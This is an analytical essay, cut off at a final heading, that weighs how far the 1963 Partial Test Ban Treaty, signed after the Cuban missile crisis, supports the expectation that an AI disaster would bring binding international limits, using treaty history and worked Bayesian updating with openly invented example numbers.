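# How much the 1963 test ban tells us about whether an AI disaster would bring binding limits

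## The 1963 precedent and the question it is asked to answer

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They signed it nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the two superpowers came closest to nuclear war. Some people who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) see a precedent here. If a bad enough scare led enemies to accept legal limits on their most important weapons, they argue, a serious AI disaster might lead rival powers to accept limits on AI. Judging how much the precedent supports this argument requires both history and probability.

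### From the crisis to the treaty

In July 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to station nuclear missiles in Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the missiles be removed. The Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, an official American account, describes how close the following days came to war. American forces went to DEFCON 2, an alert level that meant war was imminent. On 27 October a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, and Kennedy and his advisers prepared to attack the island within days. The next morning Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the missiles. Kennedy had offered to guarantee that the United States would not attack Cuba, and his brother Robert had privately told the Soviet ambassador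 that American missiles would soon leave Turkey.

Throughout the crisis each side had struggled to read the other's intentions, and the first agreement to come out of it dealt with that problem. In December 1962 the United States submitted a paper to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva proposing fast and reliable communications between capitals. American and Soviet representatives signed the hotline memorandum there on 20 June 1963. The memorandum provides for teletype machines, although the Office of the Historian describes the hotline as a telephone, as many people remember it. The Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (2021) reprints the text, including the cable route (Washington, London, Copenhagen, Stockholm, Helsinki, Moscow) and the back-up radio circuit through Tangier.

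The test ban was a much older project. Governments had been negotiating over one since 1955, and they had stuck for years on how to check that nobody was cheating underground. In the summer of 1963 it moved quickly. Kennedy announced on 10 June that the three powers would meet in Moscow, and he promised to hold no atmospheric tests unless another country held one first. On 2 July Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban that left underground tests out. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the talks opened on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled a finished text on 25 July, ten days later. The foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August. The Senate gave its consent on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October. (The JFK Library counts twelve days of talks and puts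 the vote on 23 September; the official treaty record has the 24th.)

### What the treaty restricted and what it left alone

The treaty text, which the U.S. Department of State reprints, bars each party from setting off nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, whether to test a weapon or for any other purpose, and from allowing them anywhere it controls. It also bans underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the border of the state that set them off. The parties may not encourage or take part in anyone else's forbidden tests. The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. There are no inspectors, because both sides agreed that they could already detect explosions in the three forbidden environments with their own equipment.

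The treaty left everything else legal. The parties could go on designing and building warheads, putting them on missiles and stationing those missiles abroad, so it would not have stopped Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba. They could also go on testing underground, and they did. The yearly counts in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, a chapter in a yearbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, add up to 570 American and Soviet tests of all kinds by the end of 1963. From 1964 onwards the two countries carried out 1,177 more, 683 American and 494 Soviet, all of them underground.

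Kennedy had in effect promised this in advance. He needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, because their opposition in the Senate hearings would have defeated the treaty. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, report that the Chiefs gave their support in exchange for a comprehensive and aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. They conclude that the treaty moved weapons development underground without impeding it. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, go slightly further and argue that the treaty helped the superpowers' nuclear programmes by making underground tests routine.

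France and China never signed the treaty. By Fedchenko's count, France exploded another 46 devices in the atmosphere before it stopped in 1974, and China, whose first test came a year after the treaty, exploded 23 before it stopped in 1980.

The treaty did what its makers mainly wanted on fallout, since the two largest testers permanently stopped testing in the atmosphere. But Kimball and Boese add that public pressure for a complete ban eased once the explosions were no longer visible. Negotiators did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, last reviewed in October 2025, lists it as still not in force.

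If the 1963 precedent holds for AI, it is a precedent only for a similarly limited treaty. Such a treaty might forbid one conspicuous and frightening practice, leave the development of more powerful systems unrestricted, and lack the signatures of two countries with serious programmes. The 1963 case therefore doesn't support the hope that a disaster would bring a general halt.

### Warning shots and binding limits

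A *warning shot* is an event that makes a much larger future danger clear to the public and to governments without itself being that catastrophe. The missile crisis was a warning shot because it made nuclear war vivid without leading to one. In this argument, an AI disaster must also be a warning shot. It may do great harm, but it must leave governments able to respond.

A *binding limit* is an international agreement with legal force that restricts what its parties may build, test or do. Both the legal force and the restriction are necessary, and the years around 1963 include one example without legal force and another without a restriction.

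The hotline agreement had legal force. It entered into force on the day of signature, and the United States printed it in its official treaty series, where the catalogue entry in UNT Libraries' *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding, with annex* gives it the number 5362. Each government had to keep its end of the line running and deliver messages promptly to its leader, and the annex divides the cost of renting the cable between them section by section. But the agreement placed no limits on weapons, so on 21 June 1963 both governments could build, test and deploy every weapon that they could have on 19 June. The hotline did make crises easier to manage. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, for example, the United States used it to prevent misunderstanding about the movements of its fleet.

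The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 limited testing but was not binding. For almost three years the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held no nuclear tests, a wider restraint than the 1963 treaty, which allowed underground tests. The moratorium rested on parallel public statements, and each government remained free to resume testing. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again and did so two days later. The United States followed within two weeks. Kennedy's pledge of 10 June 1963 was also a non-binding public statement.

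The treaty passes on both counts, since it forbids a class of explosions that all three parties had been setting off and it does so in law. The distinction is easy to lose when people speak loosely about what the crisis "led to". Of the two agreements of 1963, the hotline answers more directly to what went wrong in October 1962, and it is the one that does not count. (Even the hotline was not a new idea. Both governments had proposed better communications between leaders in their disarmament drafts of 1962, some months before the crisis.)

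### Two questions about a disaster

People often confuse two questions about a future AI disaster: how probable a binding limit would be after it, and how much the disaster would raise that probability. The answers can be very different.

Two quantities keep them separate. The *background rate*, written *q*, is the chance that a binding limit would have come in the same period without the shock. The *shock effect*, written *s*, is the chance that the shock itself brings a limit that would not otherwise have come. After a shock, a limit arrives either because it was on its way already, or because it was not and the shock produced it. So:

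probability of a limit after the shock = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

Suppose that diplomats are already close to a deal, so that *q* is 0.6, and that disasters do little to move governments, so that *s* is 0.1. The probability of a limit after a disaster is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%. The disaster adds only four percentage points, so this high probability is weak support for the idea that disasters bring treaties. Now suppose that no deal is in sight, so that *q* is 0.05, and that disasters move governments a good deal, so that *s* is 0.5. The probability after a disaster is lower, about 53%, but nearly all of it comes from the disaster.

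Which number matters depends on the decision. A company planning for whether it will be working under a treaty in ten years needs the total. A campaigner deciding whether to press for limits now, or to prepare drafts and wait for a shock, needs *s*. The claim people draw from 1963 is about *s*, because it holds that the disaster would itself bring about the limits.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument from 1963 has four premises:

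1. A shock came, in October 1962.
2. A binding limit followed, in August 1963.
3. The shock brought the limit.
4. An AI disaster would be a shock of the same kind.

From these its proponents conclude that an AI disaster would bring a binding limit.

The dates and the treaty text show that the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, but not that the crisis caused it. The Office of the Historian treats the causal claim as true, and lists the first steps towards a test ban among the important results of the crisis. Burr and Montford are more careful, and write that the dangers of the crisis increased both sides' interest in making progress. Some evidence points the other way. For example, the American negotiator James Goodby recalled in interviews collected by the oral-history archive ADST that he and a colleague had drafted the limited ban and put it to the Soviets in August 1962, before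 the crisis began. Even if historians agreed on what caused the treaty, it would still be a matter of judgement whether an AI disaster would be the same kind of shock.

Even if all four premises are true, they also don't establish that another shock would certainly bring a limit, because a shock that did so once need not do so again. If *s* were only 0.1, one shock in ten would still produce a treaty where none was coming, and 1963 might have been that one. The premises might still support the weaker conclusion that *s* is probably higher than one would have thought before hearing about 1963. Working out how much higher requires a rule for how far to revise one's estimate in light of the evidence.

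### Bayes' rule and a running example

That rule is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 3 mean one chance for against three chances against, which is a probability of 1 in 4, or 25%. The *prior* is the probability that someone gives to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule is:

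posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Someone wakes up and wonders whether it rained in the night. At this time of year it rains on one night in four, so the prior odds of rain are 1 to 3. She sees that the street is wet. The street is wet after 90% of rainy nights. It is also wet after 15% of dry nights, because the council sometimes sends a lorry to wash it. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 15, which is 6, so the posterior odds are 6 to 3, or 2 to 1. She should now give rain a probability of about 67%.

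The wet street would be weaker evidence of rain if the lorry came more often. If it washed the street on 45% of dry nights, the ratio would fall to 2 and the posterior to 40%. If it came on 90% of them, the ratio would be 1, and she would learn nothing about rain because the street would be just as likely to be wet either way. The strength of the evidence depends as much on how likely it is under the rival hypothesis as on how likely it is under the favoured one.

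The same arithmetic applies to treaties, and one example will carry it from here on. Its numbers are invented. They come from no survey or data set, and they serve only to show which way a correction pushes an estimate and roughly how hard. Let there be just two hypotheses about shocks of the kind that struck in 1962:

- Under hypothesis H (for high), *s* is 0.7. Such a shock usually brings a binding limit that would not otherwise have come.
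- Under hypothesis L (for low), *s* is 0.1. Such a shock seldom does.

A more realistic version would spread belief over every value of *s* between 0 and 1, but using only two values keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. For now, a single *s* also covers both cases, on the assumption that an AI disaster would be the same kind of shock.

Before considering 1963, an imagined reader gives H a prior of 20% and L the remaining 80%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Her estimate of *s* is the average of the two values, each weighted by its probability:

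0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22

She starts from a shock effect of 22%. This is her estimate of the disaster's own effect, so her probability of a limit after the disaster is higher by whatever the background rate contributes. Evidence can change the 22% only by changing how likely she thinks H is relative to L. Every ten percentage points that H gains add six points to the estimate of *s*, which ranges from 10% if she is sure of L to 70% if she is sure of H.

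## How far one case can move an estimate

Suppose that without the missile crisis there would have been no test ban in 1963, a claim that the records of the negotiations can help to test. Then one shock has led to one binding limit. Under Bayes' rule, this case is evidence about the shock effect but doesn't settle how large it is. The case can move one person's estimate by four percentage points and another's by twenty-six, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

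Bayesian probability measures how strongly a rational person should believe something given what she knows. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, a guide for political scientists who study single historical cases, point out that it therefore applies to unique events, which are of little use to a statistician who takes probabilities only from repeated trials. The Bayesian answer does, however, depend on what the person believed beforehand.

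A medical example in Humphreys and Jacobs's *Bayesian Answers*, a textbook chapter on causal inference, shows how much the prior can matter. A disease affects 1 person in 100, and a test for it gives the right result 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of being ill, though most people would guess 99%. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but 99 of the 9,900 healthy people test positive too. In odds, the prior is 1 to 99, the likelihood ratio is 99, and the posterior is 1 to 1. If the patient came from a group in which half the people were ill, the same result would mean a 99% chance of illness.

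### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how far one success should move someone who starts with no leaning. For treaties, this person starts out thinking that *s*, the chance that a shock brings a limit, is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. After learning that one shock brought a limit, she should raise her probability that the next one will from 1/2 to 2/3.

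We can find the answer without calculus by picturing a line from 0 to 1 with a marker placed on it at random, at position *s*. Each shock is another point placed at random on the line. It brings a limit if it lands to the left of the marker, which happens with probability *s*.

- The chance that the first shock lands to the left of the marker is 1/2, since either of the two points is equally likely to be the one further left.
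- The chance that the first two shocks both land to the left of the marker is 1/3, since this happens only when the marker is the furthest right of three random points.
- So the chance that the second shock succeeds, given that the first one did, is 1/3 divided by 1/2, which is 2/3.

One success therefore raises her estimate from 50% to 67%. The same reasoning gives the general *rule of succession*: after *k* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success in the next trial is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

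Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. He took recorded history to be five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that anyone who understood why day follows night would be far more confident. His rule suits a person who knows only the count of successes and failures.

To apply the rule to 1963, a person must have believed, before hearing of the test ban, that a shock had an even chance of bringing rival powers to a binding limit they would not otherwise have reached. Anyone with a passing knowledge of international politics would have started lower. Of the 67% estimate, 50 points come from this generous starting point and only 17 from the case.

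### How many cases a prior is worth

To start somewhere other than 50%, one needs a more flexible description of belief. The *beta distribution*, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a standard family of curves for beliefs about a proportion. The height of the curve at each value of *s* is proportional to

*s*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *s*)^(*b* − 1)

and its mean, which serves as the best estimate of *s*, is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(1, 1) is the flat curve that Laplace assumed. A larger *a* shifts belief towards high values of *s*, and a larger *b* shifts it towards low ones.

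Bayes' rule multiplies the height of the curve at each value of *s* by the probability of the evidence at that value. If the evidence is one success, that probability is simply *s*, so the exponent of *s* goes up by one and Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + 1, *b*). A failure multiplies the curve by 1 − *s* and gives Beta(*a*, *b* + 1). After one success the new mean is therefore

(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1)

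This is the *beta-binomial update*. The table applies it to three priors.

| Prior | Estimate of *s* before | Estimate after one success |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 18% |
| Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 14% |

The second and third people start with the same estimate but end with different ones because one was surer than the other. Humphreys and Jacobs illustrate this difference in certainty with two people who both expect half of a population to vote. One has no information and thinks any turnout equally likely, while the other has a lot of information and is confident that the figure is close to half. When *a* and *b* rise in proportion, the best estimate stays the same and the curve narrows around it.

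A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same weight as *a* + *b* observed cases. A person with Beta(2, 18) reasons as if she had already seen twenty shocks, two of which brought limits. The test ban adds a twenty-first shock and a third success, so her estimate becomes 3 in 21. For a person with Beta(1, 9), who starts with the equivalent of one success in ten shocks, it becomes 2 in 11. In general, one success closes a fraction 1/(*a* + *b* + 1) of the gap between the old estimate and 100%. That fraction is a third for Laplace's flat prior, an eleventh for Beta(1, 9) and a twenty-first for Beta(2, 18).

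The sum *a* + *b* expresses, as a number of cases, how much knowledge supports an estimate. The cases need not be real, because the knowledge could come from theory or from general experience of governments, but there should be a reason for choosing that number. A strategist who has studied twenty comparable shocks, and has defended her choice of which events to count, has some justification for shifting by only four points in response to 1963. If she had only a vague feeling that treaties are rare, shifting that little would give the feeling as much weight as twenty studied cases.

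### The running example at face value

The imagined reader starts with an estimate of 22% and with odds of 1 to 4 on H (*s* is 0.7) against L (*s* is 0.1). At face value, the evidence is that the shock brought a limit. This is seven times as probable under H as under L, so the likelihood ratio is 7:

posterior odds of H = (1 to 4) × 7 = 7 to 4

Her probability for H rises from 20% to 64%. Her new estimate of *s* is 0.64 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.1, which comes to 48%.

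A single case has more than doubled her estimate, while the same case moved the holder of Beta(2, 18) from 10% to 14%. The explanation lies in how widely each of them had spread her belief. For any prior, one success raises the estimate of *s* by the prior's variance divided by its mean. The variance is the average squared distance of the possible values from the mean. The reader's two values are far apart, so hers is large:

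0.2 × (0.7 − 0.22)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.22)² = 0.0576

Dividing this variance by the mean, 0.22, gives a rise of 26 percentage points in the estimate. Beta(2, 18) has a variance of only about 0.0043, and dividing that by its mean, 0.10, gives a rise of 4 points.

The reader gave a 20% chance to a world in which shocks usually bring limits. The holder of Beta(2, 18) had almost ruled that world out, since her prior gives *s* less than one chance in 25,000 of being above one half. A beta prior with the same mean and variance as the reader's would have *a* + *b* of about 2, so the reader's estimate of 22% is sceptical but carries the weight of only about two cases, roughly the same as Laplace's flat prior.

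Her estimate could also fall easily. If she next learned of one comparable shock that brought no limit, it would drop from 48% to 32%. If the test ban talks had failed, she would only have gone from 22% to 15%, because she had expected a failure.

The ratio of 7 also depends on which rival hypothesis she compares with H. Fairfield and Charman warn against testing a hypothesis against its bare negation, since a claim can be false in many ways. In their example, the police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other possible culprit is a stranger, but much weaker if it is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. The rival to "shocks usually bring limits" might be "shocks seldom do" or "shocks do so about a third of the time". If *s* were 0.35 under L instead of 0.1, the ratio would fall to 2, and the reader's estimate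 would rise only from 42% to 47%.

Because no prior is beyond dispute, Fairfield and Charman suggest that authors either repeat the calculation with several priors or report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own priors. With the original H and L, a reader who gives H only 5% goes from an estimate of 13% to one of 26%. A reader who thinks H and L equally likely goes from 40% to about 63%. Both accept the same ratio and raise their estimates, but the case does little to bring them together. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that the numbers assigned to qualitative evidence are fairly arbitrary. Still, using numbers makes it easier to see where two people disagree, which here is less about 1963 than about how much anyone knew beforehand.

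### Possibility and frequency

One case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. The 1963 treaty, signed soon after the Cuban missile crisis, refutes the claim that nuclear rivals are always too afraid of losing an advantage to accept legal limits on their weapons soon after a confrontation. That claim gives the events of 1963 a probability of zero, so they rule it out however likely it seemed beforehand. This holds whether or not the crisis caused the treaty. If it did, the case also refutes the claim that shocks never bring binding limits.

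A diplomat who proposes limits after a disaster can cite the test ban to answer the objection that such a thing has never happened. She can also point out that negotiators finished the text in ten days and that the ban needed no inspectors.

But one success rules out only "never", not any other frequency. Even someone who starts from Laplace's flat prior should still give a 25% chance that *s* is below one half, and her middle 90% range for *s* runs from 22% to 97%. Estimating a frequency well takes far more cases than history can offer. Pollsters need about a hundred independent answers to estimate a share near one half to within ten percentage points either way.

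### Drawing more from a single event

Organisations often face this shortage. An airline has few crashes to learn from, and an army may fight only one war in a generation. Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira (2009), in *Experiencing the Improbable*, distinguish two ways of viewing a rare event. An analyst can estimate its probability from how often such events occur, or try to make sense of it as something unique. The calculations above take the first view and reduce everything about the 1963 case to a single success.

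*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) is the best-known study of the second approach. It examines how organisations turn infrequent events into interpretations of history, and identifies two broad strategies. An organisation can experience the event more richly, or simulate experience it never had.

Richer experience means attending to more aspects of an event and considering more than one interpretation of it. March and colleagues add that organisations also use experience to discover and change their own preferences, so they may learn from an event what they want as well as what works. Someone applying this strategy to 1963 would treat the episode as a long chain of decisions. Kennedy dropped the demand for a complete ban, Khrushchev accepted a treaty without underground tests, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to support it in return for more testing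 underground. A student of the case can learn from each decision what a government gave up and what it asked for in return, and someone drafting an AI treaty could use that knowledge of how a limit can come about. But the case still contains only one shock and one treaty, however closely it is studied, and a person who counted each decision as a separate success would badly overstate what she knew about *s*.

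The second strategy widens the sample with *near-events*, which almost happened, and *hypothetical histories*, which are imagined. The argument for this is that what happened was not necessarily the most likely outcome. The Senate approved the test ban with 14 votes to spare, but opposition from the Joint Chiefs would have defeated it. Someone who knows this can see the treaty as a near failure, and may conclude that a similar shock under a less skilful president would have produced nothing.

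Near-disasters are hard to interpret. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure, and argues that organisations learn less readily from near misses than from obvious failures. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a war, which one official may take as proof that deterrence is dangerous and another as proof that it works. People tend to choose between such readings according to what they already believe. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, a review of the research, lists wishful thinking and biased probabilities among the common responses to rare events, and concludes that reactions depend most on the content and strength of prior beliefs. In a Georgetown University news story, the researcher Madsen warns that airlines may fail to use near misses outside the categories they already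 regard as dangerous.

Counting hypothetical cases as observations can also distort an estimate. Suppose a planner with a Beta(1, 9) prior updates on 1963 and gets 18%. She then runs ten war games about imaginary crises, and eight end in a treaty. If she adds these to her count as eight successes and two failures, her estimate jumps to 48%, although she has learned nothing new about how governments behave. The results reflect the assumptions of the people who designed and played the games. Such exercises can show what those assumptions imply and may expose a mistake in them.

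March and colleagues judge learning of this kind by two standards. Learning is *reliable* when an organisation's members come to share a stable, public understanding of what happened, and *valid* when that understanding helps them to explain, predict and control events. Learning can be reliable without being valid, as when an organisation teaches the same wrong story for decades, and March and colleagues say that the methods they describe guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge. Rerup and Zbaracki (2021), in *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, argue that earlier models of such learning left out conflict because they were built on the assumption that everyone involved wants new and valid knowledge. They studied four groups that drew lessons from the sinking of the ferry *Estonia* in 1994. The same caution applies to the test ban. The wide agreement that "the crisis led to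 the treaty" is a sign only of reliability, and a campaigner for AI treaties and a company that opposes them both have something to gain from a particular reading of 1963.

### Counting the case twice

The imagined reader formed her prior before considering 1963, but real strategists seldom can, because almost everyone who works on arms control or AI policy has known about the missile crisis and the test ban for years. This raises the *problem of old evidence*, a puzzle that the philosopher Clark Glymour described in 1980.

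If a person is certain that something happened, she gives it a probability of 1 under every hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the fact cannot change how likely she thinks any hypothesis is. But scientists do treat old facts as evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory could explain. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity gives the right amount, physicists counted this strongly in favour of his theory.

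One reply is to ask what the person would have believed if she had not known the fact, and to update from there. The running example stipulates that starting belief. In real life it is hard to work out, because a strategist who learned about the missile crisis at school cannot easily say what she would think of treaties without it. The philosopher Daniel Garber gave another reply in 1983, which is that Einstein did learn something new in 1915 when he found that his theory accounted for the old observation. Similarly, a person may have known about the test ban all her life without connecting it with AI. When she makes the connection, she can reasonably revise an estimate she formed without it.

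The more common mistake is to count the case twice. Suppose a strategist believes that *s* is 48%, largely because of 1963. She then reads a persuasive essay about the test ban and multiplies her odds of H by 7 again. The odds rise from 7:4 to 49:4, or 92%, and her estimate of *s* rises to 65%, even though the essay may have contained no facts that were new to her.

Double counting can also be easy to miss when a prior is based on counted cases. If a strategist's prior is Beta(2, 18) and one of its two successes is the test ban, her estimate would be 1 in 19, or 5%, without the ban, 10% with it counted once, and 14% with it counted twice.

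Fairfield and Charman's definition of evidence, as relevant information beyond one's background knowledge, guards against this. The test ban can be part of the background or part of the evidence, but not both. A strategist who is unsure which it is can work backwards. If she now puts *s* at 22% with 1963 in mind, she can divide her odds of H by 7, which lowers them from 1:4 to 1:28. Her estimate of *s* without the case would then be about 12%. If that seems far too low, 1963 probably influenced her 22% less than she supposed.

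The same care applies to other people's estimates. If an analyst asks ten arms control experts how often shocks bring treaties, averages their answers and then multiplies the odds by 7 for the test ban, the analyst has counted the ban at least twice, because all ten experts already knew about it when they answered.

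## When it is unclear that the crisis caused the treaty

The likelihood ratio of 7 depends on the assumption that there would have been no test ban in 1963 without the missile crisis. But governments had been negotiating a ban since 1955, so one may have been coming anyway. If so, the treaty is weaker evidence about the effect of shocks.

### The arithmetic of a disputed cause

How much weaker depends on the background rate, *q*. A shock passes without a treaty only if no treaty was on its way, which has a chance of 1 − *q*, and the shock also fails to produce one, which has a chance of 1 − *s*. Therefore:

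P(treaty) = 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)

This is the earlier formula, *q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*, rearranged. Suppose *q* was 0.3. Under H, where *s* is 0.7, the chance of a treaty after the crisis was 1 − 0.7 × 0.3, or 79%. Under L, where *s* is 0.1, it was 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%. So the treaty is only 2.1 times as likely under H as under L. The table shows the result for other values of *q*, for the imagined reader who started with an estimate of 22%.

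| *q* | Chance of a treaty under H | Chance under L | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate of *s* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% | 7 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 19% | 3.8 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 37% | 2.1 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 64% | 1.4 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 91% | 1.1 | 23% |

The first doubts lower her estimate the most. Raising *q* from 0 to 0.1 takes off nine points, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 takes off only two or three, because most of the possible drop has already happened by then.

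Another calculation gives the same 31%. With *q* at 0.3, the reader would have given the treaty a 45% chance in advance, including a 30% chance that it would have come regardless of the crisis. Once she knows that it arrived, she should think it about 66% likely that it would have come without the crisis. In that case the episode holds no information about *s* and her estimate stays at 22%; otherwise her estimate is 48%, as before. Weighting these estimates by 66% and 34% gives 31%.

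So two historians can agree about every detail of the diplomacy and still disagree about whether the crisis caused the treaty. With *q* at 0.3, a historian who is sure of H should think it 38% likely that the treaty would have come anyway, and one who is sure of L should think it 81% likely. Each relies partly on a general view of what shocks do, so citing either historian's conclusion as new evidence about shocks counts that view twice.

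The reader doesn't need to settle on a single value of *q*. If she thinks 0 and 0.6 are equally likely, she can use the average, 0.3. Averaging the two likelihood ratios, 7 and 1.4, would give 4.2, about twice the correct figure.

The formula assumes that a shock never destroys a treaty that was on its way, but one probably did during the test ban talks. Burr and Montford report that by the spring of 1960 the negotiators had left only two questions to their leaders: how many inspections to allow each year, and how long to suspend small underground tests. The leaders were to meet in Paris in May, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 over its territory, and the prospect of a deal at the summit disappeared. If the missile crisis had a 30% chance of wrecking a treaty in the same way, the likelihood ratio at *q* = 0.3 would rise from 2.1 to 2.5, because the background route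 would explain less of the outcome. But the same risk would make disasters less useful, on balance, to anyone hoping for limits.

The table also holds *s* fixed while *q* changes, which assumes that a shock works equally well whether diplomats have a draft ready or have never met. The value of *q* depends on the end date chosen, because without the crisis a ban was less likely by August 1963 than by 1970.

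### Signs that a ban was already coming

The idea of a ban that exempted underground tests predated the crisis by several years. In April 1959 President Eisenhower proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 kilometres. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric ban that each side would police with its own equipment. The Soviet government refused both proposals, but in November 1961 it offered its own draft. Burr and Montford describe it as a ban in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, with an open-ended moratorium on underground tests and no inspectors. The United States and Britain turned it down. By the end of 1961 both sides had offered to stop testing in the atmosphere, but they still disagreed about what to do about underground tests.

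The best evidence for a high *q* is the draft that the United States and Britain tabled in Geneva on 27 August 1962, seven weeks before an American spy plane photographed the missile sites in Cuba. They had prepared it with some care. *August 1962*, a U.S. Department of State list of diplomatic documents, includes a personal message of 1 August in which Macmillan gave Kennedy his views on an atmospheric ban. Kennedy's advisers had begun to look closely at such a ban as a fallback because the Soviet Union so firmly opposed inspection.

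The two governments tabled two drafts, and the American delegate, Arthur Dean, explained both at a private meeting the next day. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962), the governments' preferred draft would have banned all tests, with an international commission, a network of detection stations and a yearly quota of inspections. The alternative banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and needed no international machinery. Dean told the meeting that such a treaty would not take long to negotiate, and eleven months later the negotiations took ten days. The alternative draft already allowed underground tests only if no radioactive debris crossed the border, but it differed from the final treaty in some details. *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals* (1962), a Reuters report in the New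 Zealand newspaper the *Press*, mentions a clause allowing peaceful explosions if all the original parties agreed, but the 1963 treaty has no such exception.

Public fear of fallout had also been growing for years. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo yielded 15 megatons, when the testers had expected no more than 8. It contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* traces the treaty to worries about fallout and a desire to limit the arms race. Kimball and Boese count a record 178 tests by the four nuclear powers in 1962, which gave people new reason to worry about fallout.

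Both governments also had strategic reasons for a ban. Kennedy hoped to make it harder for China to build a bomb, and the Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would get one. Around July 1962, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised Kennedy that a ban confined to the atmosphere would let the United States go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

### Signs that it was not

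All of these pressures existed before October 1962 but had not been enough. The August draft shows that two of the three governments were willing to sign. The treaty also needed Soviet consent, so *q* depends mostly on what Moscow would have done.

The Soviet delegate rejected both drafts on the day they appeared. V. V. Kuznetsov explained the rejection at the private meeting on 28 August, arguing that a partial ban would make underground tests legal, speed up the arms race and give the public a false impression of progress. As evidence he quoted Dean, who had told the conference on 17 August how much weapons designers could learn from even small underground tests. The British delegate, J. B. Godber, replied that banning three kinds of test would not make the fourth any more legal than it already was. Kuznetsov also said that his government would not conclude an agreement that permitted any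 underground explosions, but it accepted such an agreement in July 1963.

If the crisis changed Soviet thinking, it did so slowly. The first Soviet concession afterwards concerned the complete ban. In a letter of 19 December 1962, Khrushchev reopened the matter by telling Kennedy that he would accept a few inspections. He attributed the offer to a supposed remark by Dean rather than to the missile crisis. By his account, Dean had told Kuznetsov on 30 October that the United States would be content with two to four inspections a year. Dean denied having mentioned so small a number, and his interpreter supported him.

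The new talks in New York in January 1963 went badly. The Soviet side would allow two or three inspections a year, and the Americans and British asked for eight to ten. Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviet delegates would not consider more than three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add even one to the offer. Burr and Montford write that he also rejected the partial ban out of hand until the late spring. He publicly accepted it in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, eight months after the crisis ended. ADST (2016) points out that the Western powers had long favoured this alternative.

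The repeated refusals make it hard to believe that *q*, the probability of a treaty without the crisis, was close to 1. A government that was about to accept a partial ban anyway would probably have shown some interest in the three it was offered. But the eight-month delay after the crisis is a reason not to put *q* at 0. Something besides the crisis has to explain why Khrushchev acted in July and not in December, and it might have led him to act even without the crisis.

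### What historians make of the change

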